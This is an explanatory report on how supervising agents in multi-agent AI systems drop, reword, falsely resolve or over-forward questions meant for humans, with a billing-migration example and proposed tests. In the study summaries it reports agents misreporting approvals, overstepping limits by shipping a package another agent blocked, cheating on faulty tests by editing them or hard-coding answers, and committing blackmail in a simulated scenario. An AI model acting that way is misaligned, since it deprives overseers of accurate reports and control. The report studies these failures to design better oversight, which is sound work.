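A supervising agent with clear written limits can still mishandle questions. It can drop a question, answer one it should have forwarded, change a question's meaning, approve a request too readily, or forward so much that the person stops reading. Researchers have recorded several related failures in agent teams, but a designer has to test a particular system to learn how often it mishandles questions.

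### How questions go wrong

A supervising agent drops a question when it neither answers nor forwards it. It may leave the question out when it merges reports, or finish the job while the question is still open. Suppose worker 4's question about the duplicates arrives while the supervising agent is writing the synthesis document, and the agent keeps writing, submits the document and ends the session. The examples here are invented, like the billing case itself. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that lead agents routinely submitted their work before other agents had replied to them, and did so more in larger teams. Those lead agents were waiting for answers, whereas the billing agent owes one, but in both cases the agent can finish with a question still open.

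A false resolution occurs when a supervising agent answers a question that should have gone to a human. This can happen when the agent mistakes a passing comment for a decision. For example, a worker asks whether to keep the old invoice numbers, and the supervising agent finds a three-year-old email in which an accountant calls new numbers "tidier". The agent tells the worker to issue new ones, although the accountant never decided to change them. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for supervising agents, found a similar shortcut with facts. When a plausible but wrong transcript accompanied the original image or recording, supervising agents tended to trust the transcript instead of giving the original to a worker that could see or hear it.

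Rewording causes harm when the supervising agent shortens a question for a busy reader and cuts the detail the decision depends on. For example, Worker 4 asks whether it may delete 212 records, nine of them with open refunds. The head of billing reads "May we clean up some duplicates?" and says yes. The agent can also drop conditions from the reply when it relays an approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this scope distortion, and their examples include agents that dropped or altered price ceilings and approval requirements when they passed a task on.

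A supervising agent may approve a request too readily because the worker gives reasons for it and nobody argues against it. Suppose each billing worker has to compare invoice totals in the old and new systems, which takes an hour. Worker 6 asks to skip this because its records look clean. The supervising agent agrees, since somebody can compare the totals later, and over the next day it gives eight other workers the same answer. Each approval is defensible, but the company then switches off the old system with nine-tenths of the totals unchecked.

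If a designer tells the supervising agent only that missing a human-only question is serious, the agent may forward too much. If it forwards all 50 questions, the head of billing has to read 42 that someone else could have settled. After a morning of questions about temporary file names, approval fatigue may lead them to approve the 212 deletions as quickly as everything else.

All of these failures leave traces, provided the system stores the right things:

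| Failure | Trace in the logs | What the system has to store |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Dropping | A question is open or missing when the final document goes out | Item numbers, and each change of status with its time |
| False resolution | The agent answered, but the project's rules name a person | Who answered, when, and from what source |
| Rewording | The human's version lacks a number, a condition or an exception | Both versions, and the human's exact reply |
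| Approving too readily | The agent refuses almost nothing, or approves before opening the evidence | All requests, including refused ones, and which files the agent opened |
| Forwarding too much | The person's replies get faster and shorter, and many answers were in the files | When the person opened and answered each question |

Some of these traces are weak evidence. A supervising agent that never refuses anything may have sensible workers, and a person who replies quickly may be getting easy questions. Dropped questions and false resolutions are easier to establish, because software can compare the records without judging anybody's reasons. For instance, it can flag an answer attributed to the head of billing that arrived four seconds after the question, too soon for a person to have written it.

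### What studies of agent teams have counted

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems that worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read 150 logs closely and drew up a list of failures. Three annotators then labelled small samples independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. The final list had 14 kinds of failure, and OpenAI's o1 model used it to label all the logs.

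Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern questions and answers. Going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and withholding crucial information for 0.85%. These are apparently shares of the failures found, not of the runs, since all 14 percentages add up to about 100. If so, these three kinds made up roughly one failure in ten, and agents failed to ask eight times as often as they withheld crucial information.

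The figure for withholding may be too low. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show that an agent lacked information without showing whether another agent withheld it or the agent itself ignored or lost it. In one of their examples, a worker didn't tell the supervising agent what format a username needed, and the supervising agent didn't ask. The logins failed repeatedly, and the task failed. The label was "withholding", though a question from the supervising agent could also have solved the problem.

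Cemri and colleagues didn't measure whether questions reached a person, so their results are only indirect evidence about forwarding. Most of their runs used GPT-4o and other models that are now old. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that a system's design affects its performance even when the model stays the same. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, a subordinate agent could end a discussion without the CEO agent's agreement. Giving the CEO agent the final say raised task success by 9.4%.

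*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 definitions to three small models before and after training them to work together. The trained models less often ignored each other's input or went ahead without clarification. But the share of conversations with withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. Because this figure is per conversation, it isn't comparable with the 0.85%. The results suggest that an agent can get better at using what it hears without getting better at passing information on, which forwarding requires.

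Agents may have more trouble scrutinizing information than sharing it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 456 runs with communication failures. In 156 of them, agents accepted poor reasoning or made little use of strong evidence. In 98, they understood the task or its terms differently, as two billing workers might if each defined "active customers" in its own way. Only 29 involved an agent failing to clearly share information it had.

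Shekkizhar and colleagues studied much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. One agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval record in the agreed place. Others acted on expired approvals. A security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the software release shipped it anyway.

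They also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents in a single company's project may behave differently from those they studied, and Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how often. Still, these failures evidently persist in newer models.

The quality of the finished work is a poor guide to how well a supervising agent handled questions. In one of their negotiations, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information. The new billing system could also pass every technical test after the supervising agent had made three decisions that belonged to the head of billing.

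### The CEO agent in Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a supervising agent ruled on a worker's requests in a small but real business. In the second phase, a Claude model named Claudius ran shops in Anthropic's offices, and another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its CEO. Seymour Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Customers, mostly Anthropic staff, enjoyed talking Claudius into bad deals.

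The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole revenue from a sale. A designer who counted only discounts would have concluded that the approvals were working.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the approver is careless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many approvals were wrong. The fall in discounts is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic improved the prompts and the staff grew tired of pressing for deals. But Anthropic concluded that the CEO agent wasn't much help, and that the business may have become profitable despite it.

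One incident shows the limits of a second agent more clearly than the totals do. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and Seymour Cash called the price lock "Brilliant!" and drafted terms. Then a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. No rule about forwarding questions would have helped, because neither agent had one. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

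Procedure did help. Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made its offers more realistic. Anthropic also gave Claudius no means of payment, so it had to go to a human before every purchase, even if both agents were sure they had nothing to ask.

Project Vend measured approvals between two agents. It didn't measure whether Seymour Cash passed the right questions on to people.

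### Errors that both agents share

How much a second agent adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose the worker is wrong in 30% of cases and the supervising agent in 15% (invented figures). The supervising agent works out its own answer to each question, and any disagreement goes to a person, who settles it correctly. An error then survives only if both agents give the same wrong answer.

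| | Errors independent | All the supervising agent's errors shared |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 15% |
| Only the worker wrong | 25.5% | 15% |
| Only the supervising agent wrong | 10.5% | 0% |
| Both right | 59.5% | 70% |

If a worker is wrong in 30% of cases and the supervising agent in 15%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of cases, and review catches 85% of the worker's errors. If the supervising agent has the same error rate but all its errors fall on cases the worker also gets wrong, both are wrong in 15% of cases, and review catches only half of the worker's errors.

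Real pairs of agents probably fall between independent and shared errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both agents are wrong in about 9.4% of cases, and review catches 69% of the worker's errors. Agreement between the agents is a misleading sign of quality here. They disagree on 36% of questions when their errors are independent but only 15% when their errors are shared, so the pair with weaker review looks more reliable to an observer.

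A designer can measure the overlap by separately giving both agents the same 200 questions with known answers. At these error rates, the worker gets 60 wrong and the supervising agent 30. If both are wrong on about 9, their errors look independent. If both are wrong on 25, the supervising agent is mostly repeating the worker's mistakes.

Using a different model for the supervising agent may reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar text can also share errors. Giving the supervising agent different evidence is likely to help more. If it reads only worker 4's summary, it will tend to accept that code 2 means "partly paid", whatever model it runs on, but it might find a counterexample if it opens the invoice table.

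A question that only a human should decide may never reach one if the worker and supervising agent both wrongly believe that no human needs to decide it. For example, if both regard deleting duplicates as routine tidying, neither will raise the matter. A software rule can block the deletion regardless of what either agent believes.

### Evidence that tiers can help

Layers of agents have improved decisions in at least one medical setting. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three tiers of agents, modelled on how cases move from nurse to physician to specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case, gives its confidence and reasoning, and says whether the case should go to a higher tier. One agent's flag is enough to start an escalation, but the next tier can reject it and send the case back with feedback.

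With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. It also answered 92.0% of a set of health questions correctly, compared with 91.3%. Only the triage gain is clearly larger than the stated margins of error.

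In Kim and colleagues' study, agents that called for a human despite being more than 90% confident had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. So these calls were triggered by the stakes rather than doubt about the answer, and high stakes would also be a good trigger for calling a human about the billing workers' deletions. Kim and colleagues also instructed some agents to play down risks and resist escalating. The more such agents they added, the worse the system did, though it held up better than two other multi-agent systems.

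They also varied which tier had the strongest models. Putting them in the lowest tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier, and putting the weakest models there was less safe. This counts against the common practice of using small models as workers to save money, because a case that the lowest tier misjudges may never reach a higher tier.

In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, so people can evidently improve the result when a case reaches them. Kim and colleagues recorded when their agents called for a human but didn't test whether those were the right cases. For human-only questions, a billing designer shouldn't copy the power to reject an escalation, because the supervising agent could then send worker 4's question back unanswered.

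### Testing with planted questions

The closest precedent for measuring forwarding directly is the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, which counts how many planted gaps an agent asks about. But there the agent asks a simulated human itself, with no supervising agent in between. A designer can adapt the method by planting questions whose proper addressee is known and checking where they end up:

1. The people who set the project's rules write the questions and agree who should answer each one, before anybody runs the test.
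2. The tester mixes human-only questions with questions that the supervising agent should answer, in about the proportions of real work.
3. The tester enters them in the question queue under the workers' names. This happens in a copy of the system, with made-up customers and no access to real records.
4. A stand-in for the head of billing logs every question it receives and gives a prepared reply.
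5. Someone compares each question's destination with the agreed list and reads the forwarded text against the original.

The test questions need careful vetting. Trinh and colleagues rejected any planted gap that failed one of seven criteria, which included being realistic, having a single clear resolution, and not revealing the answer to another gap. They also checked that at least one model passed most of the time once it had the missing information. This check matters for the billing test too, because if the agent can't handle a question even when given the decision, its failure is weak evidence about how it forwards questions.

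Some test questions should come with misleading evidence, such as the accountant's email about tidier invoice numbers, because an agent that forwards a question when the files contain no answer may still answer it when it finds something plausible. Others should be requests that the agent ought to refuse, since otherwise an agent that always agrees would score as well as a careful one.

The wording of a test question also must not reveal whether the supervising agent should forward it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents contacted others mainly when the task named the documents those others held. By the same logic, an agent that forwards "Does the head of billing want these deleted?" may not forward "Should these go?"

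Entering questions directly in the queue tests only the supervising agent. To test the whole route, the tester hides an unanswered question in the files and waits for a worker to find it. Comparing the two results shows where questions get lost. If the supervising agent forwards 85% of the questions it receives but only 40% of the hidden ones reach a human, the workers are losing more questions than the supervising agent is.

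Suppose the tester plants 60 human-only questions and 315 others, the same ratio as in the billing case. The supervising agent forwards 90 questions, and 51 of them are human-only (these results are invented):

| What happened to the human-only questions | Number |
| :- | :- |
| Forwarded with the meaning intact | 47 |
| Forwarded with a changed meaning | 4 |
| Answered by the supervising agent | 6 |
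| Dropped | 3 |

The agent forwarded 51 of the 60 questions (85%), but only 47 (78%) arrived intact. Software that copies questions word for word would prevent the 4 alterations, and counting item numbers would reveal the 3 omissions. Preventing the 6 false resolutions requires blocking the agent from giving answers that the rules reserve for a person.

Of the 90 forwarded questions, 57% needed a human. The other 39 would take the head of billing nearly two hours at three minutes each. The 57% figure depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test. The agent forwarded about 12% of the 315 questions that didn't need a human. If the test had included only 60 such questions and the agent had forwarded them at the same rate, it would have forwarded about 7, and 88% of all forwarded questions would have needed a human. A test with equal numbers of both kinds would therefore make the agent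 look much more selective than it would be in real work.

Reporting the two percentages separately is better than combining them. Trinh and colleagues' harmonic mean gives missed and needless questions equal weight, which is reasonable for questions about missing facts but not for requests for permission to delete records.

### How certain the result is

Sixty questions leave a good deal of uncertainty. For a proportion p observed in n trials, the Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing it, is

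(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 51 out of 60, it runs from about 74% to 92%.

A perfect score isn't conclusive either. As with the review of design choices, 60 results without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. At that rate, a project with 8 human-only questions has a 34% chance of missing at least one. At a miss rate of 15%, the chance is 73%. To rule out miss rates above 1%, the tester would need about 300 questions in a row without a miss.

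These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Running 12 questions five times each also gives 60 results, but an agent that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If n results come in groups of m with a correlation of r within each group, they are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent results. With r at 0.5, the 60 results are worth 20, and the interval for 85% widens to between 64% and 95%. A tester with a fixed budget learns more from new questions than from repeats.

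### Retests and real logs

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompts and product that produced it. The tester should repeat the test whenever any of these changes, including when the vendor makes the change, as with the one that turned Claude Code's plan approval into a formality.

Small changes are hard to detect. If the agent forwards 51 of 60 questions before an update and 45 after it, the rate drops by ten points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of 24. Using the same questions both times makes a change easier to detect. Suppose exactly six questions changed outcome, all for the worse. If the update made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6).

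If a company reuses its planted questions, developers may adjust the prompts until the agent passes those particular questions. Trinh and colleagues published 200 of their tasks and kept 100 private for this reason. A company can similarly withhold a third of its planted questions from the people who write the prompts.

Real logs can reveal failures that the planted questions don't cover. The most useful questions to sample are those the supervising agent settled itself, since a false resolution never reaches anyone who could complain. Suppose the agent settled 2,000 questions in a month, and a reviewer reads a random 100 and finds 3 that belonged to a human. The estimate for the month is 60, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 170. The reviewer should also check every answer that led to something irreversible, because a random sample will probably miss most of them.

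A language model can read far more logs than a person can. On a set of logs labelled by human experts, the o1 annotator of Cemri and colleagues got about 94% of labels right. That figure overstates its ability to find failures, because most failures are absent from most logs and marking them absent is usually correct. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (62% without examples in its prompt), and 83% of those it reported were real. A model like this can pick out logs for a person to read, but it can't certify that the rest are free of failures, especially if it tends to miss the same problems as the agents it is judging.

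### What planted questions cannot show

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for remarks about being evaluated when they tagged their logs, and a billing tester can do the same, though an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. A tester who plants questions one at a time in a quiet system also learns little about how the supervising agent copes when ten workers ask at once and its context window is nearly full. The tester should plant some questions late in long, busy runs.

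The test ends when a question reaches the stand-in, which reads everything. It doesn't measure whether the real head of billing would read the question, understand it and have time to think about it.

A tester also cannot plant a kind of question that nobody has thought of. A team preparing a test for Project Vend would be unlikely to include the law on onion contracts. Reading real logs is more likely to reveal such cases, but only if the reader knows the business well enough to notice a question that both agents missed.

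## Getting the right questions to a human, and what oversight is left

A forwarded question is useful only if a person reads it, understands it and answers in time. This depends on what information comes with the question, when it arrives, and how many other questions the person has already answered that day. The person also has to know the work well enough to judge it, and relying on agents may erode that knowledge.

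### What should arrive

The head of billing hasn't followed the migration and opens the question between two other jobs. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader at the company who coached his agents to repeat the key context, so that a person can catch up quickly. For the duplicate records, a forwarded question could look like this (details invented):

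> 4-1. May I delete the company's 212 apparent duplicate customer records, listed in duplicates.csv, from the old system? Nine belong to customers with open refunds. This question is for the head of billing, and the records will stay where they are until it is answered.
>
> Supervising agent's view: delete 203 and keep the nine with open refunds. I have read worker 4's report but have not opened the records.
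>
> Options: delete all 212, delete 203, archive all 212, or leave them all.
>
> Cost of waiting: low. Worker 4 has other work, but the old system has to stay on until this is settled.
>
> Evidence: [duplicates.csv] [How worker 4 matched the records]

When the supervising agent gives its view, it includes what it has checked, because a recommendation based only on worker 4's report is hardly a second opinion. It lists doing nothing as an option, because the head of billing, if offered only deletion and archiving, might not realise that the records can stay. It also gives a specific consequence of waiting, which is harder to exaggerate than "urgent".

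A recommendation can sway a reader even when it is separate from the question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The software could hide the supervising agent's view until the head of billing has picked an option. This takes a few seconds per question and leaves a record of how often the person and the agent disagree.

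A link to the evidence helps only if the reader knows what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The message about the duplicates could therefore suggest a check that might prove worker 4 wrong, such as whether two matching records have different bank details.

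### How closely people look

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. But most of the commands are probably harmless, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too.

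An experiment separates the two explanations better. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A head of billing may check their own customers' records more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make automated review the default. The decline over a session seems more likely to occur in real work too, since it fits other research on approval fatigue.

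Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Attention doesn't explain the whole difference, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, people evidently push back when they get a whole decision to consider. The question about the 212 records is closer to a plan than to a prompt that shows a single database command.

People may also struggle to notice when an agent should have asked them something. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) screened 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities about AI agents. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. Checked against human labels, the model was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

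The posts contained 6,623 separate failures. In 276 of them (4.2%), the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have gone ahead. These counts don't show which problem is more common, because people are more likely to write a post about a deleted database than about a needless question.

Mittal and colleagues then showed short scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. How often a failure appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many of these users had experienced it. Participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated acting without asking as both severe and hard to notice. Needless questions scored only 1.93 out of 5 for severity.

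Participants estimated noticeability themselves, and only 14 to 17 of them rated each failure. But the pattern makes sense. A person sees every needless question immediately but learns of a missing one only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the cause. For a designer who adjusts a system in response to complaints, then, few complaints are weak evidence that the supervising agent forwards enough questions.

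### Immediate interruptions and batches

Each interruption takes more of a person's time than the answer alone. Suppose the head of billing needs 3 minutes to answer a question and 10 minutes to get back into other work (invented figures). Answering the 8 human-only questions as they arrive takes 104 minutes, while answering them together takes 34.

Batching reviews and questions is common advice. The engineer Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends reviewing several agents in one sitting instead of returning to each one after losing the context. The leader in Anthropic's account had his agents batch their questions and limit how many things each person saw at once. Neither source provides measurements of the effect.

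The drawback is that questions wait longer. Let T be the hours between batches, s the minutes a person loses each time they switch to the batch and back, and λ the number of questions that arrive in an hour. Let w be the loss, in minutes, for each hour that a question waits. If questions arrive evenly, each waits T/2 on average, so the total loss per hour is

s/T + λwT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2s/(λw)). In the earlier queueing example, s is 10 and λ is 3.2. If w is 1 because the workers have other things to do, the best interval is two and a half hours. All 8 questions arrive in that time and fit into one batch. If waiting counts 16 times as much (w = 16), the best interval is a quarter as long, or about 38 minutes.

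The formula uses an average, and some questions are far from average. A designer should take those out of the batch:

| Route | When it suits | Example (invented) | Main risk |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Immediate interruption | Damage is spreading, or most workers are stuck | The new system has begun to email customers wrong invoices | If interruptions are frequent, the person stops reading them closely |
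| Periodic batch | Workers have other work, and nothing irreversible happens meanwhile | Writing a currency into invoices the company has already issued | Answers come late, and the last items get less attention |
| Direct line | The supervising agent is part of the problem or hasn't passed the question on | The supervising agent has told worker 4 to delete the duplicates without permission | The person gets the worker's view without the wider picture |

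A batch of questions should be short and start with those about the actions that are hardest to undo. The testers' decline in attention suggests that a question about deleting records shouldn't come after fifty others.

### A direct line from worker to human

A direct line lets a worker send a question to a person without going through the supervising agent. This matters most when the worker doubts the supervising agent's own instructions, because asking the same agent again will probably produce the same answer. It also helps when the supervising agent has left a human-only question in the queue for, say, an hour. The software can send the supervising agent a copy of the question, so that it can add its view but can't delay the question.

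If workers could use the line for everything, the head of billing would get 50 questions again, so it makes sense to restrict the line to questions that the project's rules reserve for a person, overdue questions, and objections to an instruction. Some software also brings in a person without waiting for an agent to ask. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

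Experimental evidence suggests that agents behave better when they have somewhere to report a problem. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests. Some tests rejected correct solutions, so an honest agent could fail. An agent could cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected answers directly into its program.

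Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority. Some had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, some had both, and some had neither. A further group got only a brief instruction in the prompt. Each arrangement had 360 runs:

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
| :- | :- |
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
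| The written policy | 9.7% |
| Both tool and policy | 5.3% |

The agents solved about as many problems with the tool and policy as without them. Of their 154 reports, 153 correctly named the fault. With both in place, only two of the eight models cheated, both of them Gemini models. One of these cheated slightly more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

In an earlier experiment, Gomez tested ten models in a simulated scenario in which they could commit blackmail. A reporting channel reduced the share of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%.

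Agents often seem to have known about the faults without reporting them. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of the later experiment's 1,800 runs, but mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 12%. Every problem had a real fault, yet agents used the reporting tool in only 16% of runs when they had it alone and in 26%, the highest rate, when they also had the policy.

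The tool's instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to cheating, so Gomez can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of that advice. She had excluded six models that rarely cheated, which means the 23.6% rate is not typical of models in general.

A billing worker could face a similar conflict. Suppose a check rejects worker 4's customer table until the duplicates are gone. The worker could pass the check by deleting records it has no permission to delete, or, if it has a direct line, it could report the problem instead. Gomez's results suggest giving workers both the line and a written rule about when to use it, then monitoring whether they follow the rule.

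Other parts of the result may not apply to worker agents. Gomez tested single agents that reported outside the project, while a worker normally reports to a supervising agent that is trying to finish the job. She measured whether agents filed accurate reports, not whether anybody acted on them. She also points to research in which misaligned agents in a group filed false reports to eliminate competitors. A person who receives a direct report therefore needs to know for certain which worker sent it, and should check it before acting.

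### Sending the answer back

An answer often affects workers other than the one that asked. Suppose worker 2 asks whether to keep the old invoice numbers, and the head of billing says yes. By then, workers 5 and 9 have assumed the opposite and issued new numbers for 600 invoices. If only worker 2 hears the answer, the company ends up with two numbering systems.

The software should store the head of billing's exact reply under the question's item number and deliver it to every worker whose task involves invoice numbers. Each worker then confirms that it has read the reply and reports any earlier work that conflicts with it. Confirming receipt alone isn't enough, because workers 5 and 9 have to find and correct their 600 invoices.

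Workers that start later need the answer too, in their briefs or in a file of decisions that they read first. That file should include any conditions attached to the answer. If the head of billing approves deleting 203 duplicates "for this migration", the next project's workers shouldn't read that the company deletes duplicates.

People also change their minds. If the head of billing reverses the decision about invoice numbers on Thursday, somebody has to know which workers received Wednesday's answer. A delivery list shows this, and the software can signal those workers to stop the affected work before it sends the new answer.

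### One person with several supervising agents

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes the system Oskar Groth uses to run Cindori, a Mac software company, alone. Each product or area of work has its own supervising agent, which gives tasks to workers and brings their questions to him in one place. Another agent above these keeps a company-wide list of open work, follows up on anything that has stalled and sends him a digest each morning of what needs him. The company's board has a list called "Needs Oskar".

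His output, measured in commits, rose sharply. One product, Backdrop, had 363 commits from January to early September 2026, and 2,028 in the two weeks from the end of September. Groth notes that he used to work for a day or more before committing, so the comparison exaggerates the change. The number of commits also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

A second product had 662 changes merged in five days, or about 132 a day. If Groth spent three minutes on each (an invented figure), he would need more than six and a half hours a day for that product alone. Instead, a fresh agent reviews a change before it is merged. Groth now calls himself the bottleneck.

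In an earlier version that used OpenAI's Codex, he often opened individual workers' threads because the coordination wasn't good enough. He says the supervising agents became much better at bringing him what he needed after he switched to Claude Opus 5.5. He is in a good position to judge the questions he gets, but it is much harder for him to judge what the digest leaves out, because a question can pass through two supervising agents before it reaches the digest.

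### Should agents settle the routine questions?

Approval fatigue is one argument for letting agents settle routine questions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the reviewer's performance didn't decline during long sessions.

The engineering leader in Anthropic's account at first had people review every decision and mark the ones that required human input. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions directly to a person. Some teams at Anthropic also limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with the results and maintain skills that matter to them.

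Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent designs damage the abilities that oversight depends on. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator loses practice but must still handle the unusual cases, which need the most skill. In the billing case, a head of billing who no longer handles ordinary duplicates may not realise that a record with an open refund is different.

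They also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired person approves confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If developers train later models on those approvals, the models learn to produce more such plans, which people examine even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, because approval is easier to measure than careful judgement.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, which cites research on aviation and other automation, people's accounts of supervising coding agents, and early studies such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't show whether or how quickly a person loses the ability to judge questions from a supervising agent.

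Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that people rarely read explanations in depth and that explanations can be wrong.

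Defenders of filtering can reply that sending the head of billing all 50 questions wouldn't preserve much skill either, because approving temporary file names is poor practice for judging refunds. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept this, since they also want to let agents act within defined limits so people can concentrate on decisions that need human judgement.

Their objection to filtering is harder to answer, because a shorter queue reduces fatigue but doesn't give anyone practice. Automated filters also have trouble judging whether the user consented. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

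The two sides therefore disagree more about what else the person should do than about how many questions to forward. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, which is like the planted-question test but tests the person. They add that whoever approves an action shouldn't benefit from it. If the head of billing's bonus depended on finishing the migration by Friday, someone else should decide about the deletions.

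For the billing case, a sensible compromise is for the head of billing to answer the 8 forwarded questions and 5 of the other 42, chosen at random. The head of billing should answer those 5 before seeing the supervising agent's answers. At three minutes per question, this takes 39 minutes instead of 24. The extra questions give the head of billing some practice with ordinary cases and reveal some of the supervising agent's mistakes.

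Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of such measures: people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and records of how fast someone approves requests amount to workplace surveillance. If managers use those records to rate staff, people will learn to wait a minute before clicking "approve".

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are those whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Moving billing records probably doesn't count as high-risk, but deciding which customers can get credit might. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, an amendment in July moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

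The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
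- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

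Article 14 doesn't require a person to answer every question, and it has no separate rules for supervising agents. But a person who reads only the supervising agent's summary would have trouble monitoring ten workers for anomalies. A stop button would presumably have to halt the workers as well as the agent that started them. The power to reverse an output is little help once a worker has permanently deleted a record, so a person has to be able to step in before the deletion.

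The duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias looks weak given the research on attention. Knowing that people tend to click "approve" doesn't stop a tired person from doing it. A designer who is serious about effective oversight would also limit the number of requests and test whether people catch errors.

In 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework to guide organisations in deploying agentic AI responsibly. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should limit agents' autonomy and access from the start and define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the framework recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring, because people may rely too much on the agents.

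Checkpoints work for the human-only questions that a company can foresee. A checkpoint before every deletion would catch the duplicates even if worker 4 never asked about them. But like a permission prompt, it would miss a worker's misreading of "active customers". To catch that kind of mistake, the company still needs workers that ask questions and a supervising agent that passes them on.

### What an overseer can reconstruct later

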